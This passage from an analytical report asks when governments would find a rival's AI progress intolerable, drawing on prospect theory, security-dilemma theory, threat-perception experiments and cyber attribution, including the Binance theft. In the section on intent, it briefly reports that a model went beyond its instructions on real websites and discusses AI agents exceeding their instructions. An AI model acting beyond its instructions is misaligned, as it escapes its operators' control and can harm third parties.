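This also makes a settlement harder. Fearon argued that because war is destructive, there should always be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, Maresca (2025) replaces Fearon's calculating states with ones that follow prospect theory, and finds that sometimes no such deal exists. In a simplified version, two states each feel entitled to all of something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning it in a fight. With the exponent of 0.88, a sure loss of 45.5 feels as bad as an even chance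 of losing all 100. Each state therefore demands at least 54.5, so together they demand at least 109, which is more than the 100 available.

Fighting also has costs, which bring the demands back below 100 if they are high enough. In one of Maresca's examples, with moderate biases and low costs, no deal is possible when each side's chance of winning is between about a third and two-thirds. A willingness to gamble to avoid losses can produce this result, as can misjudging probabilities, but loss aversion alone can't.

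This result is mathematical and uses no data about real disputes. The problem is most severe when both sides claim everything, and milder in smaller disagreements. Negotiators who count their own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains will want more than they give. Using Tversky and Kahneman's numbers, a government that gave up something worth 10 would want about 25 in return, and so would its rival.

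The main uncertainty is how quickly governments adjust their reference points. Levy found few answers in the research, except that people's choice of reference point is subjective and poorly understood. The theory doesn't predict whether officials will treat a lost lead as normal within months or still be trying to recover it a decade later.

### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Evidence from a real government has to show what its leaders compared their options with, and that usually requires a record of what they said in private. In *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton counts Japan's decision on 1 December 1941 to go to war among the best documented in history. The United States had cut off Japan's oil. Japan's leaders could give up much of what they had conquered in China, wait while their reserves ran down, or fight a much stronger country.

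Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed transcripts of the leaders' meetings and compared the reference point behind each argument with how risky a policy the speaker recommended. The two were systematically related, as prospect theory predicts. Levi and Whyte conclude that the group saw a choice between losses, and seems to have decided on war because it wanted to avoid losses that were otherwise certain.

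A government without any psychological bias might have made the same decision. Japan's navy would weaken as its oil ran out, which made preventive war more attractive than waiting. The transcripts help to separate the two explanations, because in them riskier advice goes with a particular way of describing the situation. But the connection could run in either direction, since a minister who already wanted war had reason to describe peace as ruin.

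Levy warned that the reference point people express in a meeting may be a tactic, because they try to influence what their colleagues count as a loss. Without a good record, an analyst can also choose a reference point afterwards to fit whatever a leader did. Levy's example is Saddam Hussein, whose refusal to leave Kuwait after invading it in 1990 fits two accounts. He may have already come to see Kuwait as his and gambled to avoid losing it. Or he may have still compared everything with the situation before the invasion, found that situation unacceptable and thought a war was worth the risk.

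More than twenty years after Levy's review, *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* (Vieider and Vis, 2019) found that political scientists were still applying the theory selectively and rationalising after the fact. The best remedy is to establish the reference point from separate evidence, ideally from before the decision. For AI, a researcher could record now whether officials describe a smaller lead as a loss, then check later whether those officials favour riskier measures.

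Levy also objects that leaders rarely have a safe option. People in laboratory experiments choose between a certain amount and a gamble with known odds, but in a crisis doing nothing is also a gamble, and nobody knows the odds of either course. The sabotage example has this weakness, because no government could be certain of losing exactly 9 months by waiting. If waiting instead meant an even chance of losing 18 months or nothing, the average loss would still be 9 months, but the value of waiting would improve from −15.6 to −14.3. The government would then wait, because sabotage has a value of −15.0 before any adjustment for misjudged probabilities.

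The theory can predict risk-taking only if the analyst can tell which option is riskier. One reply is that officials' beliefs matter more than the true odds. Levi and Whyte describe leaders who believed that losses were certain unless they fought, whether or not they were right. In AI policy, officials who are convinced that a rival will catch up may be more willing to gamble than officials who think it might, even though the second group faces a less predictable future.

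### What trade disputes add

A single war can't show whether governments regularly behave this way. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve*, an article in *Political Psychology*, covers 100 cases under Section 301, an American law that lets the government retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. In these disputes, American officials fought harder and held out longer when they were trying to prevent a loss than when they were trying to win something new.

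Prospect theory would predict this, and a hundred cases are stronger evidence than one. But whether a dispute involved a loss or a gain wasn't random. An industry that might lose existing sales has workers and factories to defend, and may lobby much harder than an industry hoping to enter a new market. Officials could then fight harder over losses because of the lobbying, even if they don't feel losses more strongly than gains.

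Levy's review suggests a further difficulty, because a calculating government can also value what it has more than what it lacks. That preference means a larger L in the rule for when to act, so economists can fit loss aversion into their usual models as long as the reference point stays fixed. Those models can't easily explain a government choosing differently when only the description changes, and the trade disputes don't test for that. The disputes make it more plausible that a government would give up more to keep an AI lead than to gain one, but they don't show whether calling the same outcome a loss would move its threshold.

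### Are politicians any different?

Experiments can test that by giving two groups the same choice in different words. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014) describes Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problem, a choice between two programmes to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the safe programme saves 200 people and the risky one has a one-third chance of saving everybody. In the other, 400 people die under the safe programme, and the risky one has a two-thirds chance that everybody dies. Both versions describe the same two programmes, so someone who calculated carefully would choose the same one each time.

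In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave this problem to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to samples of the public. Their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report the share who chose the risky programme.

| Who chose | When the options described lives saved | When the options described deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
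| 154 members of parliament | 41% | 80% |
| 1,557 members of the public | 36% | 71% |

The wording roughly doubled the politicians' willingness to gamble, and it affected the public about as much. The experiment also varied how accountable the politicians would be for the decision, but this had no clear effect. The results for individual countries are less certain, particularly in Israel, where only 29 politicians took part and the difference between the two versions was small.

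Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians favoured a policy more strongly than the public did when it was described as the status quo. In another test, 84% of 382 politicians agreed to put another $100 million into a loan programme that had fallen short of its target, compared with 71% of the public. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep funding a failing programme because of the money already spent on it. The evidence for that is weaker, because support was no higher when the programme had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million, and some politicians may just have liked the programme.

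Other researchers have found politicians somewhat less biased than other people. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) tested Dutch members of parliament on choices with real payoffs and on invented political decisions. The politicians departed from careful calculation in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but by less than others did. *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* (Vis and Stolwijk) reports that in the same experiment, the politicians became more willing to take risks over losses, as other people do, but were less prone to misjudge probabilities. In the experiment in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians also violated the standard theory less than students did.

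These studies all find that politicians are biased in the predicted direction, though they disagree about how much, perhaps because they used different tasks. Their agreement on the direction is fairly good evidence that experience in office doesn't remove the effect of a reference point. It is weaker evidence about a real AI crisis, when officials would have advisers, more time than a questionnaire allows and far more to lose. Levy reports that larger payments reduce some of these biases in the laboratory but don't eliminate them. In one study, Chinese students who could earn three times their normal monthly income in a session still gave small chances too much weight, although no experiment can offer stakes like those of a war.

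Linde and Vis also asked which reference point politicians use when they could lose votes or lose on policy, and votes seemed to matter more. If the same holds for AI, a leader's willingness to take risks might depend less on the country's lead in AI than on the next election. A leader who was falling in the polls might gamble to restore a shrinking lead that a popular leader could accept.

### From politicians to governments

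Levy's third objection is that prospect theory is about individuals and doesn't explain how their preferences combine into a government's decision. A cabinet could be more careful than its members, for example, since one minister's doubts might temper another's panic. The theory also doesn't explain how two governments' decisions affect each other, though Maresca's model is a start on that.

Loss aversion in individuals may shape a government's decisions in some cases. Where one person decides, that person's psychology may be enough to explain what the government does, and Levy gives Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union as examples. Elsewhere, voters can have a similar effect. If they punish a government more for losing a 12-month lead than they would reward it for gaining one, even a minister with no loss aversion will defend the lead as if losing it were unbearable.

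Groups don't reliably correct the bias either. Older research found that groups often made riskier choices than their members would alone, and later work found that discussion could push them towards either risk or caution. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, tested whether groups make less hawkish decisions than individuals. He found that group discussion probably doesn't make people less willing to take risks of this kind, according to Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022).

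Discussion might still change the starting point itself. Levy mentions that groups may settle on a compromise between their members' starting points, which would make large swings less common. He also expects officials to argue over the starting point deliberately. A defence minister may compare a three-month lead with last year's twelve months, while a finance minister may compare it with having no lead at all. In the sabotage example, whichever minister persuaded the others would have decided whether the government acted.

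## Do insecure governments draw the line earlier?

Baseline insecurity is how threatened a government already feels before a new AI capability appears. Two established theories of international relations suggest that a frightened government will find a rival's progress intolerable sooner than a confident one. Prospect theory partly suggests the opposite, because a further loss hurts less when someone has already lost a lot. Some recent experiments go further and suggest that people see more danger when they feel powerful than when they feel weak.

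Part of the conflict comes from confusing how soon a government feels threatened with how much risk it will take in response. A government can feel threatened for years and do nothing because it has no effective response.

### Why vulnerable states should react sooner

When a state arms to protect itself, it often makes other states less safe, even if it means them no harm. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that it is most severe when a state would suffer terribly if it wrongly trusted a rival. States that could survive such a mistake can wait for clearer evidence.

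Suppose two governments have each promised to hold back a dangerous AI project, and neither can check on the other. Each values the outcome at 10 if both hold back, 8 if it races alone and 4 if both race. The two differ only in what happens to them if they hold back and the other cheats. (The numbers are invented.)

| Government | Value if it alone holds back | Keeps its promise while the chance of cheating is below |
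| --- | --- | --- |
| Resilient | 2 | 50% |
| Vulnerable | −34 | 5% |

Both would like the deal to last, but the vulnerable government abandons it on a tenth of the suspicion.

Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could ignore small wars on the Continent and stop an aggressor once his intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers all around it and would already have been in grave danger by then. It therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics, which British leaders rejected.

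Officials act on the vulnerability they feel, though, and people in the same government can feel it differently even when they face the same circumstances. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". American officials could divide in the same way over the danger of losing the lead in AI.

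Stephen Walt (1988) argues in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* that states ally against the country that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. In his balance-of-threat theory, the threat a country poses depends on its power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet Western Europe allied with the United States.

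Walt's theory, like Singer's formula, implies that a government will tolerate less AI capability in a hostile rival, but Walt offers no way to calculate how much less. Distance probably matters less for AI than it did for armies, because a cyberattack can cross an ocean.

One of Walt's cases also shows that a weak state can feel threatened almost a year before it acts, so an observer who judged its fear by its actions would date that fear too late. Soviet troops stayed in Iran when British and American troops left after the Second World War, and by late 1945 Iranian officials were pressing Washington for help. But in August 1946 the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, invited three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet, probably as a tactical concession. He removed them in October, shortly before the United States announced that it would sell Iran weapons.

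### Does a country that is already behind mind less?

Under the value function from the previous section, a country that falls from level with its rival to 9 months behind feels a loss of 15.6. A country that falls from 12 months behind to 21 also loses 9 months but feels a loss of 12.8, nearly a fifth less. If a government acts only after a felt loss of more than 15, only the first country acts.

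This depends on what officials in the second country compare themselves with. If they still measure from parity, they feel the extra loss less. If they now see being 12 months behind as normal, they feel the full loss of 15.6, and the difference between the two countries disappears. Levy's evidence that people are slow to get used to losses supports parity as the reference point, but it comes mostly from individuals.

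The country that is behind should also be more willing to take risks to catch up. Suppose a government could try to steal a rival's model, with equal chances of gaining 12 months and of being set back by retaliation. Officials who are level with the rival would accept a setback of up to about 5 months. Officials who are 12 months behind would accept one of up to about 14, even though the attempt loses time on average if the setback is longer than 12. The trailing government may therefore react less to each piece of bad news but be more willing to gamble.

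A government may still do nothing, either because every remedy's drawbacks outweigh its benefits or because domestic politics prevents it from acting. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) describes states that fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or respond feebly. He calls this underbalancing and expects it mostly in fragmented states, where domestic politics constrains the leaders.

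### Experiments in which power increases fear

Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* (*International Organization*, 2025) that a sense of power should make people exaggerate threats, contrary to the assumption that power makes them feel safe. He reasons that people who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on intuition (gut feelings, mental shortcuts and existing beliefs), which tends to exaggerate threats.

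In his main experiments, participants imagined leading a country whose neighbour was, or might be, developing nuclear weapons. All were told there was a 10% chance that the neighbour would eventually use the weapons against their country. Some read that their country was much more powerful and that a strike on the neighbour's nuclear sites had a 90% chance of success. Others read that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike had a 10% chance of success. The American version added a third group, who read that their country was much weaker and that a strike had a 5% chance.

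Pomeroy's *Supplementary Appendix* (2024) gives the full results, along with two smaller experiments about the United States itself.

| Participants | Comparison | Difference in perceived threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 880 adults in Beijing, 2021 | Much stronger than the neighbour, or equal | +0.25 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| 1,434 American adults, 2024 | Much stronger than the neighbour, or much weaker | +0.24 on a seven-point scale |
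| 269 American adults, 2021 | American power rising, or declining | +0.33 on a seven-point scale |
| 984 American adults, 2023 | A 20-second time limit, or none | +0.23 on a seven-point scale |

The second row shows how strongly people agreed that the neighbour probably had aggressive intentions. The last experiment tested intuition and did not vary power. Participants imagined being president while China held military exercises near Taiwan. Those with a timer on the screen were more likely to call China a serious threat, and they rated its intentions as 0.18 points more aggressive. If officials react similarly, a fast-moving AI crisis could make a rival look more dangerous to them because they would have less time to think.

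These differences are all small, but they are the opposite of what is usually expected. On Fearon's account, for example, a declining state should feel more threatened than a rising one. In the third experiment, however, participants who read about American decline reported fewer threats.

The nuclear experiments have a serious weakness as a test of power, because Pomeroy also gave the powerful country a strike that would almost certainly work. People may be more willing to admit a problem when they have a solution, whether or not they feel powerful. The American results somewhat support this explanation. Participants with equal power and a 10% chance of a successful strike rated the neighbour's intentions only 0.08 points more aggressive than those in the much weaker country with a 5% chance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If power itself raised perceived threat, moving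 from much weaker to equal should probably have had a clearer effect.

Willingness to attack is even harder to interpret. On a ten-point scale, support for a strike was 1.21 points higher among Americans given the powerful country than among those given the weak one. But someone carefully calculating the odds would also favour a strike more when it was more likely to succeed. In the rule for when to act, raising the chance of success from 5% to 90% divides the threshold by 18, even if power has no psychological effect.

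Pomeroy's evidence that intuition explains the results has a similar problem. His index of intuitive thinking accounts for the whole effect on perceived intentions and about three-quarters of the effect on support for a strike. But one of the index's three questions is whether it would be better to take risky military action now than to face possible losses later. Someone with a 90% chance of success could agree on the basis of calculation rather than intuition.

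The Beijing survey also asked people beforehand whether other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China. Pomeroy reports that power amplified the effect of this belief, but the coefficients in the appendix don't fit that description well. As coded, each step up in the belief measure lowers perceived threat by 3.03 when the countries are equal and by 1.08 when the participant's country is stronger, so power weakens the link. If higher scores actually meant less suspicion, the negative sign would make sense, but then power would have raised fear most among the least suspicious people.

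### Do real officials feel this way?

The experiments used convenience samples of ordinary adults. To study people closer to government, Pomeroy reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, interviewed in Moscow. The respondents included people from ministries, the legislature and the security services, but also journalists, academics and business people. To get a single score for each respondent's sense of Russian power, he combined three questions about whether Russia's influence and military strength had grown.

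People with higher scores were more likely to say that the United States threatened Russia's security (a coefficient of 0.76 for the yes-or-no answer). They also rated NATO expansion as more dangerous and Ukraine as more hostile, each by 0.18 points on a five-point scale for every extra point in their score. These results control for age, military service, general attitudes to force and membership of the ruling party.

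These findings are correlations, and loyalty to the government could explain some of them. Someone who accepts the government's account may believe both that Russia has grown stronger under Vladimir Putin and that the West is hostile. Party membership is a crude measure of that loyalty because many supporters never join.

Powerful states might also report more threats because, as Jervis notes, growing power usually brings new commitments, which a state then needs still more power to protect. He quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that generals kept finding new places to guard on the route to India: "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India". A country that leads in AI might likewise start to see every foreign data centre or chip factory as part of its own security. In the Russian survey, people who thought their country's interests extended beyond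 its borders saw more danger from the United States and NATO but less hostility from Ukraine, whereas the sense of power went with more perceived threat from all three.

In a Harvard dissertation, Yin (2017) argues that citizens of a powerful country expect it to win its conflicts, so they put less effort into checking what their government says about foreign threats. The government could then exaggerate threats in public while its officials remained calm in private.

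Pomeroy used software that measures how closely words are associated to study 300 volumes of American diplomatic and security records from the Cold War. Words about threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. Most of the records were internal, which suggests that the pattern was not just for public consumption. But the strength words included "power" and "capacity", which officials would use in almost any discussion of a military threat, however they felt. Officials might also have talked about strength because they were already worried.

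The journal published an erratum to *The Damocles Delusion* (2025) in May of that year, which anyone reusing the figures should check.

Feeling powerless can also go with intense fear. Oren (2025), in *Threat Perception in International Relations*, examines the memoir of Naoto Kan, Japan's prime minister during the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Kan felt "painfully powerless" and considered evacuating the whole Tokyo area. This is one leader's recollection of an accident, with no enemy to assess, so it doesn't directly contradict the experiments. It may be a better guide than they are to how a leader would feel on losing control of an AI system.

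The experiments also do little to weaken the main claim about vulnerability. Pomeroy gave every participant the same 10% chance of attack, which removed a weak state's usual reason for being more afraid. Outside the laboratory, a weak state may face a 20% chance where a strong one faces 2%, and that difference could easily outweigh a quarter of a point on a questionnaire. A sense of power may well make officials exaggerate a given danger, but the evidence doesn't show that strong states are more frightened overall.

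### Is "threat" one thing?

Perceived threat may also be too broad an idea for a single theory. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Building from the Brain*, distinguishes threat as a danger, such as an enemy's tanks, from threat as a signal, such as an enemy's statement that it will attack unless it gets its way. In AI, a rival's powerful cyber model would be a danger, and the rival's warning that it will destroy a data centre unless a training run stops would be a signal.

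She used 15 meta-analyses of brain scans, covering more than 500 studies and 11,000 people, to test common assumptions about both. One assumption is that people weigh the harms of war, such as deaths and lost territory, as if they were financial costs. She compared patterns of brain activity across 126 of the studies and found no support for this. Another is that people who receive a threat treat the sender's intentions as unknowable and reason about the sender's interests or character instead. In 392 studies, neither kind of reasoning engaged the same brain systems as thinking directly about someone who means harm.

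Activity in those systems is associated with an exaggerated sense of the harm and a stronger desire to blame and punish. Landau-Wells suggests this could partly explain why coercive threats so often provoke resistance, and why making a threat more credible may not help.

None of the volunteers was deciding whether to go to war, and economists could reply that their models only need to predict choices, not describe what happens in the brain. Still, her findings are a reason to be careful with L, the single number that represents a government's loss in the rule for when to act. L puts citizens' deaths, lost prestige and public disorder on one scale, and officials may never combine them that way.

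Sorting AI dangers into threats to life, status and order seems useful because the three could push policy in different directions, though Landau-Wells doesn't make this distinction. A model that helps people make a virus threatens lives, which is a reason to restrict it everywhere, including at home. A rival's better model may threaten only a country's status, and the natural response is to build faster. An authoritarian government may see a model that spreads forbidden political ideas as a threat to order and block it, even if it looks harmless to others. Nobody has tested whether officials divide AI threats this way.

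### Leaders, seconds and dependants

The theories make different predictions about which country would first find another's AI progress intolerable. None of them is about AI, so the table is an inference from their arguments.

| View | The AI leader | A close second | A middle power that uses others' models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security dilemma | Late, if it could survive losing its lead | Early, if it might never catch up | Earliest, if a supplier could cripple it by cutting off access |
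| Balance of threat | Early if the second looks hostile | Early if the leader looks hostile | Early only if a supplier looks hostile |
| Prospect theory, measured from parity | Late, while it is still ahead | Early, because the first months behind hurt most | Late, because further months hurt less |
| Sense of power | Earliest | Fairly early, especially if it is rising | Latest |

If the leader measures from its old lead instead of from parity, prospect theory predicts that it too will react early.

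Prospect theory predicts that countries that feel behind will take the boldest gambles, but in Pomeroy's experiments the strong were readier to strike. The middle power would probably be cautious on either view, since its supplier could retaliate by withdrawing the models that its hospitals and banks use. It might buy from two suppliers, build a weaker model of its own or ask for international rules. Walt allows that very weak states may side with the country they fear. So a middle power could be terrified and still stay quiet, and its fear would show only in its private discussions.

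In September 2026, 20 countries appealed for control of frontier models, without the United States or China. These countries look more like the vulnerable states Jervis describes than the relaxed ones Pomeroy describes. But they were worried about the technology as well as about other governments, so their appeal is weak evidence against Pomeroy.

Tracking the same officials over time would provide better evidence. If they worry more about a rival as their own country's lead grows, and the rival hasn't become more hostile, that favours the sense-of-power explanation. If they relax after their country installs better cyber defences, that favours the security dilemma. Walt's theory would gain support if a border clash changed their view of a rival's AI when the AI itself had not improved. To test prospect theory, a researcher would compare reactions to the same nine-month setback in a country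 that had been level with its rival and one that was already far behind.

A cheaper test would repeat the nuclear experiment with a rival's AI project in place of the bomb, and vary the country's power separately from the chance that sabotage succeeds. If only the chance of success raised perceived threat, a government might start to find a rival's project intolerable when its own hackers improved, even if neither country's position in the AI race had changed.

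## How does doubt about who is responsible move the line?

If malicious software cuts the power to a city and investigators suspect that an AI model wrote it, officials face several problems that they call attribution. They have to trace the attack to whoever ran the model and decide whether that person meant to cause a blackout, made a mistake or lost control of an AI system. If a foreign state has a similar model but hasn't attacked anyone, they have to guess its intentions from what it can do. Good evidence on one problem may not help with the others, and each kind of doubt can move a danger threshold.

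### From punishing use to preventing possession

A government can tolerate a dangerous capability in other people's hands if it can deter them from using it, but it can punish only a culprit it has identified. In a made-up example, an attack would bring the attacker 10 units of benefit and punishment would do it 50 units of harm, so the attacker should hold back if the chance of punishment is above 20%. If the chance is only 10%, the punishment would have to do more than 100 units of harm to deter it.

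Blaming the wrong party weakens deterrence further. If a state has a 30% chance of being punished when it attacks and a 15% chance of being punished for someone else's attack when it doesn't, restraint lowers its risk by only 15 percentage points. If punishment means a loss of 50, restraint reduces the state's expected loss by 7.5, which is less than the 10 it would gain by attacking.

Officials who expect punishment to fail can try to stop the capability from existing or spreading. Imagine that 20 foreign groups have a model that can break into hospital networks. Without fear of punishment, each group has a 5% chance of attacking in a given year, and the victim loses 10 in each attack. The expected loss from all 20 groups is therefore 10 a year. Keeping the model away from all of them would mean losing 4 a year in trade and research.

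| Groups with the model | Share of attacks that punishment deters | Expected yearly loss | Cheaper policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80% | 2 | Tolerate possession and punish use |
| 20 | 30% | 7 | Prevent possession |
| 60 | 80% | 6 | Tolerate possession and punish use, if prevention now costs more than 6 |

With 20 groups, the government should tolerate possession only if punishment deters at least 60% of attacks. Below that, it should move its threshold from use of the model to possession, even though the model is the same. As more groups get the model, attacks also become harder to trace because there are more suspects, so limiting possession early may help keep deterrence working.

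However, a limit on possession requires officials to know who has the model, and anyone can copy a stolen model onto a few drives. Finding a hidden copy might be harder than tracing an attack. Governments may therefore prefer to restrict something they can see, such as chips and data centres. All of this is an inference from the logic of deterrence, not a finding about AI policy.

### How well can governments trace an attack?

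The case for limiting possession is weaker if tracing works better than officials fear. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how investigators trace an intrusion. At the technical level, they ask how the intruder got in. They then piece together the whole operation and build a profile of the attacker. At the political level, they ask who was responsible and why. Forensic evidence may settle how the intruder got in, but identifying a motive takes hypotheses and judgement, so uncertainty tends to grow as the questions become more political.

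How well investigators can identify who is responsible depends on their skill, the time they have and how careful the attacker was. In a crisis, political leaders may make decisions before the evidence is available. Rid and Buchanan recall the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which raised the question of whether the gunman was an agent of the Serbian state.

But they argue that attackers can't reliably hide online, contrary to the popular view. Investigators have long traced attacks successfully, and a single mistake by an intruder can leave a vital clue. Egloff agrees in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at tracing attacks and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

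States also accuse others without publishing proof. In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a virus that had infected computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, then mentioned Iran's cyber activities a few paragraphs later. He offered no evidence of a link, but the international press widely understood him to be blaming Iran. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution*, states often base such claims on intelligence they won't share, so outsiders continue to have doubts.

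Rid and Buchanan write that governments decide when attribution is "good enough for action". A government willing to punish at 70% confidence may deter attackers who could never be convicted in court. But if its confidence is accurate, three in ten of the punishments it imposes at that level will fall on the wrong party.

Rid and Buchanan took almost all their examples from published company reports, which probably include more solved cases than unsolved ones. They also studied only cyber attacks. Someone who used AI to design a biological virus might leave no server records to follow, so governments could face more pressure to limit possession of biological capabilities than cyber ones.

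### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI said North Korea was responsible (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, dismissed the accusation as "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*).

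The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the Binance theft before Binance had published an account of how the theft worked. Binance's chief executive said the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). But investigators don't always start with the technical evidence, and the FBI already knew TraderTraitor from earlier thefts.

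Binance's own report followed on 3 November, and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the steps it describes. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues. In September they approached another engineer through a recruitment site, interviewed him for a job at a fake company, and gave him a coding test containing malicious software. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the exchange's wallets.

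Commentators had blamed AI before any of this was public. On 30 October, Sinkewicz (2026) reported an expert's warning that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking (*Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). Security experts then told Bloomberg that North Korean hackers may be using AI to research targets and trick employees, though nobody had confirmed it (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*).

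Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagreed about what was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that it was the attackers' use of the victim's AI, and that none of the other steps required a model.

These accounts support different policies, so a government could be certain that North Korea committed the theft and still not know which policy to choose. If the attackers' own models made the theft possible, governments have a reason to limit who can get such models. If Binance's tool gave them a way in, the remedy is better security for AI tools inside companies. If AI made little difference, the theft is a poor reason to move any AI threshold.

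The case also suggests that deterrence can fail even when tracing works. The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. Greig cites figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis that put losses from suspected North Korean hacks since 2021 at more than $13 billion. If the FBI is right, the main problem may be that North Korea, already under heavy sanctions, has little fear of further punishment. Rid and Buchanan warned that attackers may stop worrying about being caught if they face few consequences. Better tracing wouldn't solve that, so officials might still try to keep dangerous models out of North Korea's hands.

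### Did anyone mean to do it?

Even perfect tracing can leave officials unsure what happened. Investigators might trace the blackout to an AI agent in a rival's military laboratory without knowing whether a commander ordered the attack, the agent went beyond its instructions, or a third party hijacked it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had gone beyond its instructions on real websites.

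A deliberate attack should make the victim think its rival is more hostile and tolerate less AI capability from that rival. An accident is evidence that such systems fail, whoever owns them, so it should also lower the threshold the victim sets for its own companies. A government that mistakes an accident for an attack may punish its rival while leaving its own companies free to cause a similar accident.

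States have a reason to exploit this doubt. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how they can hide their part in an attack by delegating it to non-state agents. An AI agent could serve the same purpose, because the claim that it acted on its own would be hard to disprove. A government that expected this excuse might hold states responsible for everything their AI systems do. This would help deterrence, but it would also give states a reason to conceal genuine accidents. An incident channel between the United States and China could help, provided each side sometimes believed the other's explanations.

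### Why a rival's actions look deliberate

When the evidence is unclear, officials have to judge what kind of state they are dealing with. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) argues that common errors of judgement make suspicious and aggressive advice more persuasive than it should be.

The most relevant error here is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character or intentions and overlook their circumstances. In an experiment by Jones and Harris, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what the writers really believed. Even when readers knew that the writers had been told which side to take, the position in the essay strongly influenced their estimates.

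People make the opposite error when a distrusted opponent does something friendly. Heradstveit interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, and found that they tended to attribute an adversary's hostile acts to its character but its positive acts to circumstances. Officials who think this way will see a rival's large training run as a bid for dominance, but if the rival cancels one, they will assume it ran out of chips and learn little from its restraint.

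Thinking harder may not help, because in another experiment, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives of other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. Pomeroy found that a time limit also raised perceived threat, so extra time may be useful only if officials spend it checking evidence instead of speculating about motives.

Kahneman and Renshon list six other biases. Two, loss aversion and risk-taking to avoid losses, come from prospect theory. Another is overconfidence. In a wargame, players who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to overrate their chances, although the effect was statistically significant only for men.

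People also overestimate how obvious their intentions are to others, a bias called the illusion of transparency. During the Korean War the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, thought China could have no doubt that the UN forces advancing towards its border meant it no harm. China sent almost 800,000 troops to fight them. American officials who know that an AI project is defensive could make the same mistake and assume that Beijing knows it too.

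People also discount proposals because of who makes them. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. An offer to open data centres to inspectors might likewise lose some of its value just because a rival made it.

The last bias, pseudo-certainty, could affect a rival threshold directly. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where players could take either a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45. Players had to choose in advance, and 74% took the "certain" $30. But when other people were offered the same overall odds as a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 58% preferred the $45. In the first version, people seem to have ignored the 75% chance that they would never reach the second stage.

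Officials might do the same with the claim that a rival with superintelligence would certainly dominate them. If the rival has a 10% chance of building it, the chance of dominance is at most 10%, well below the 40% threshold in the earlier example. An official who forgets that the rival may never build it will treat dominance as certain and want to act.

Kahneman and Renshon caution that most of the experiments behind the biases didn't involve international conflict, and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They noticed the hawkish pattern by chance while compiling a list of biases and found no deep reason for it, so it may partly reflect which biases psychologists have chosen to study. They also acknowledge that suspicion is sometimes right. In the 1930s, European politicians were too ready to attribute Hitler's actions to Germany's circumstances.

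It is also hard to decide how much suspicion is too much. Kahneman and Renshon compare leaders with an imaginary objective observer, but acting on weak evidence may be reasonable for a state as exposed as Jervis's Austria.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even an unbiased official needs reliable information about what a rival is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may not have it. This is a serious problem for MAIM, the standoff in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, because a state has to act before the rival succeeds, based on its estimate of the rival's progress. A nuclear power can instead threaten to retaliate after an attack.

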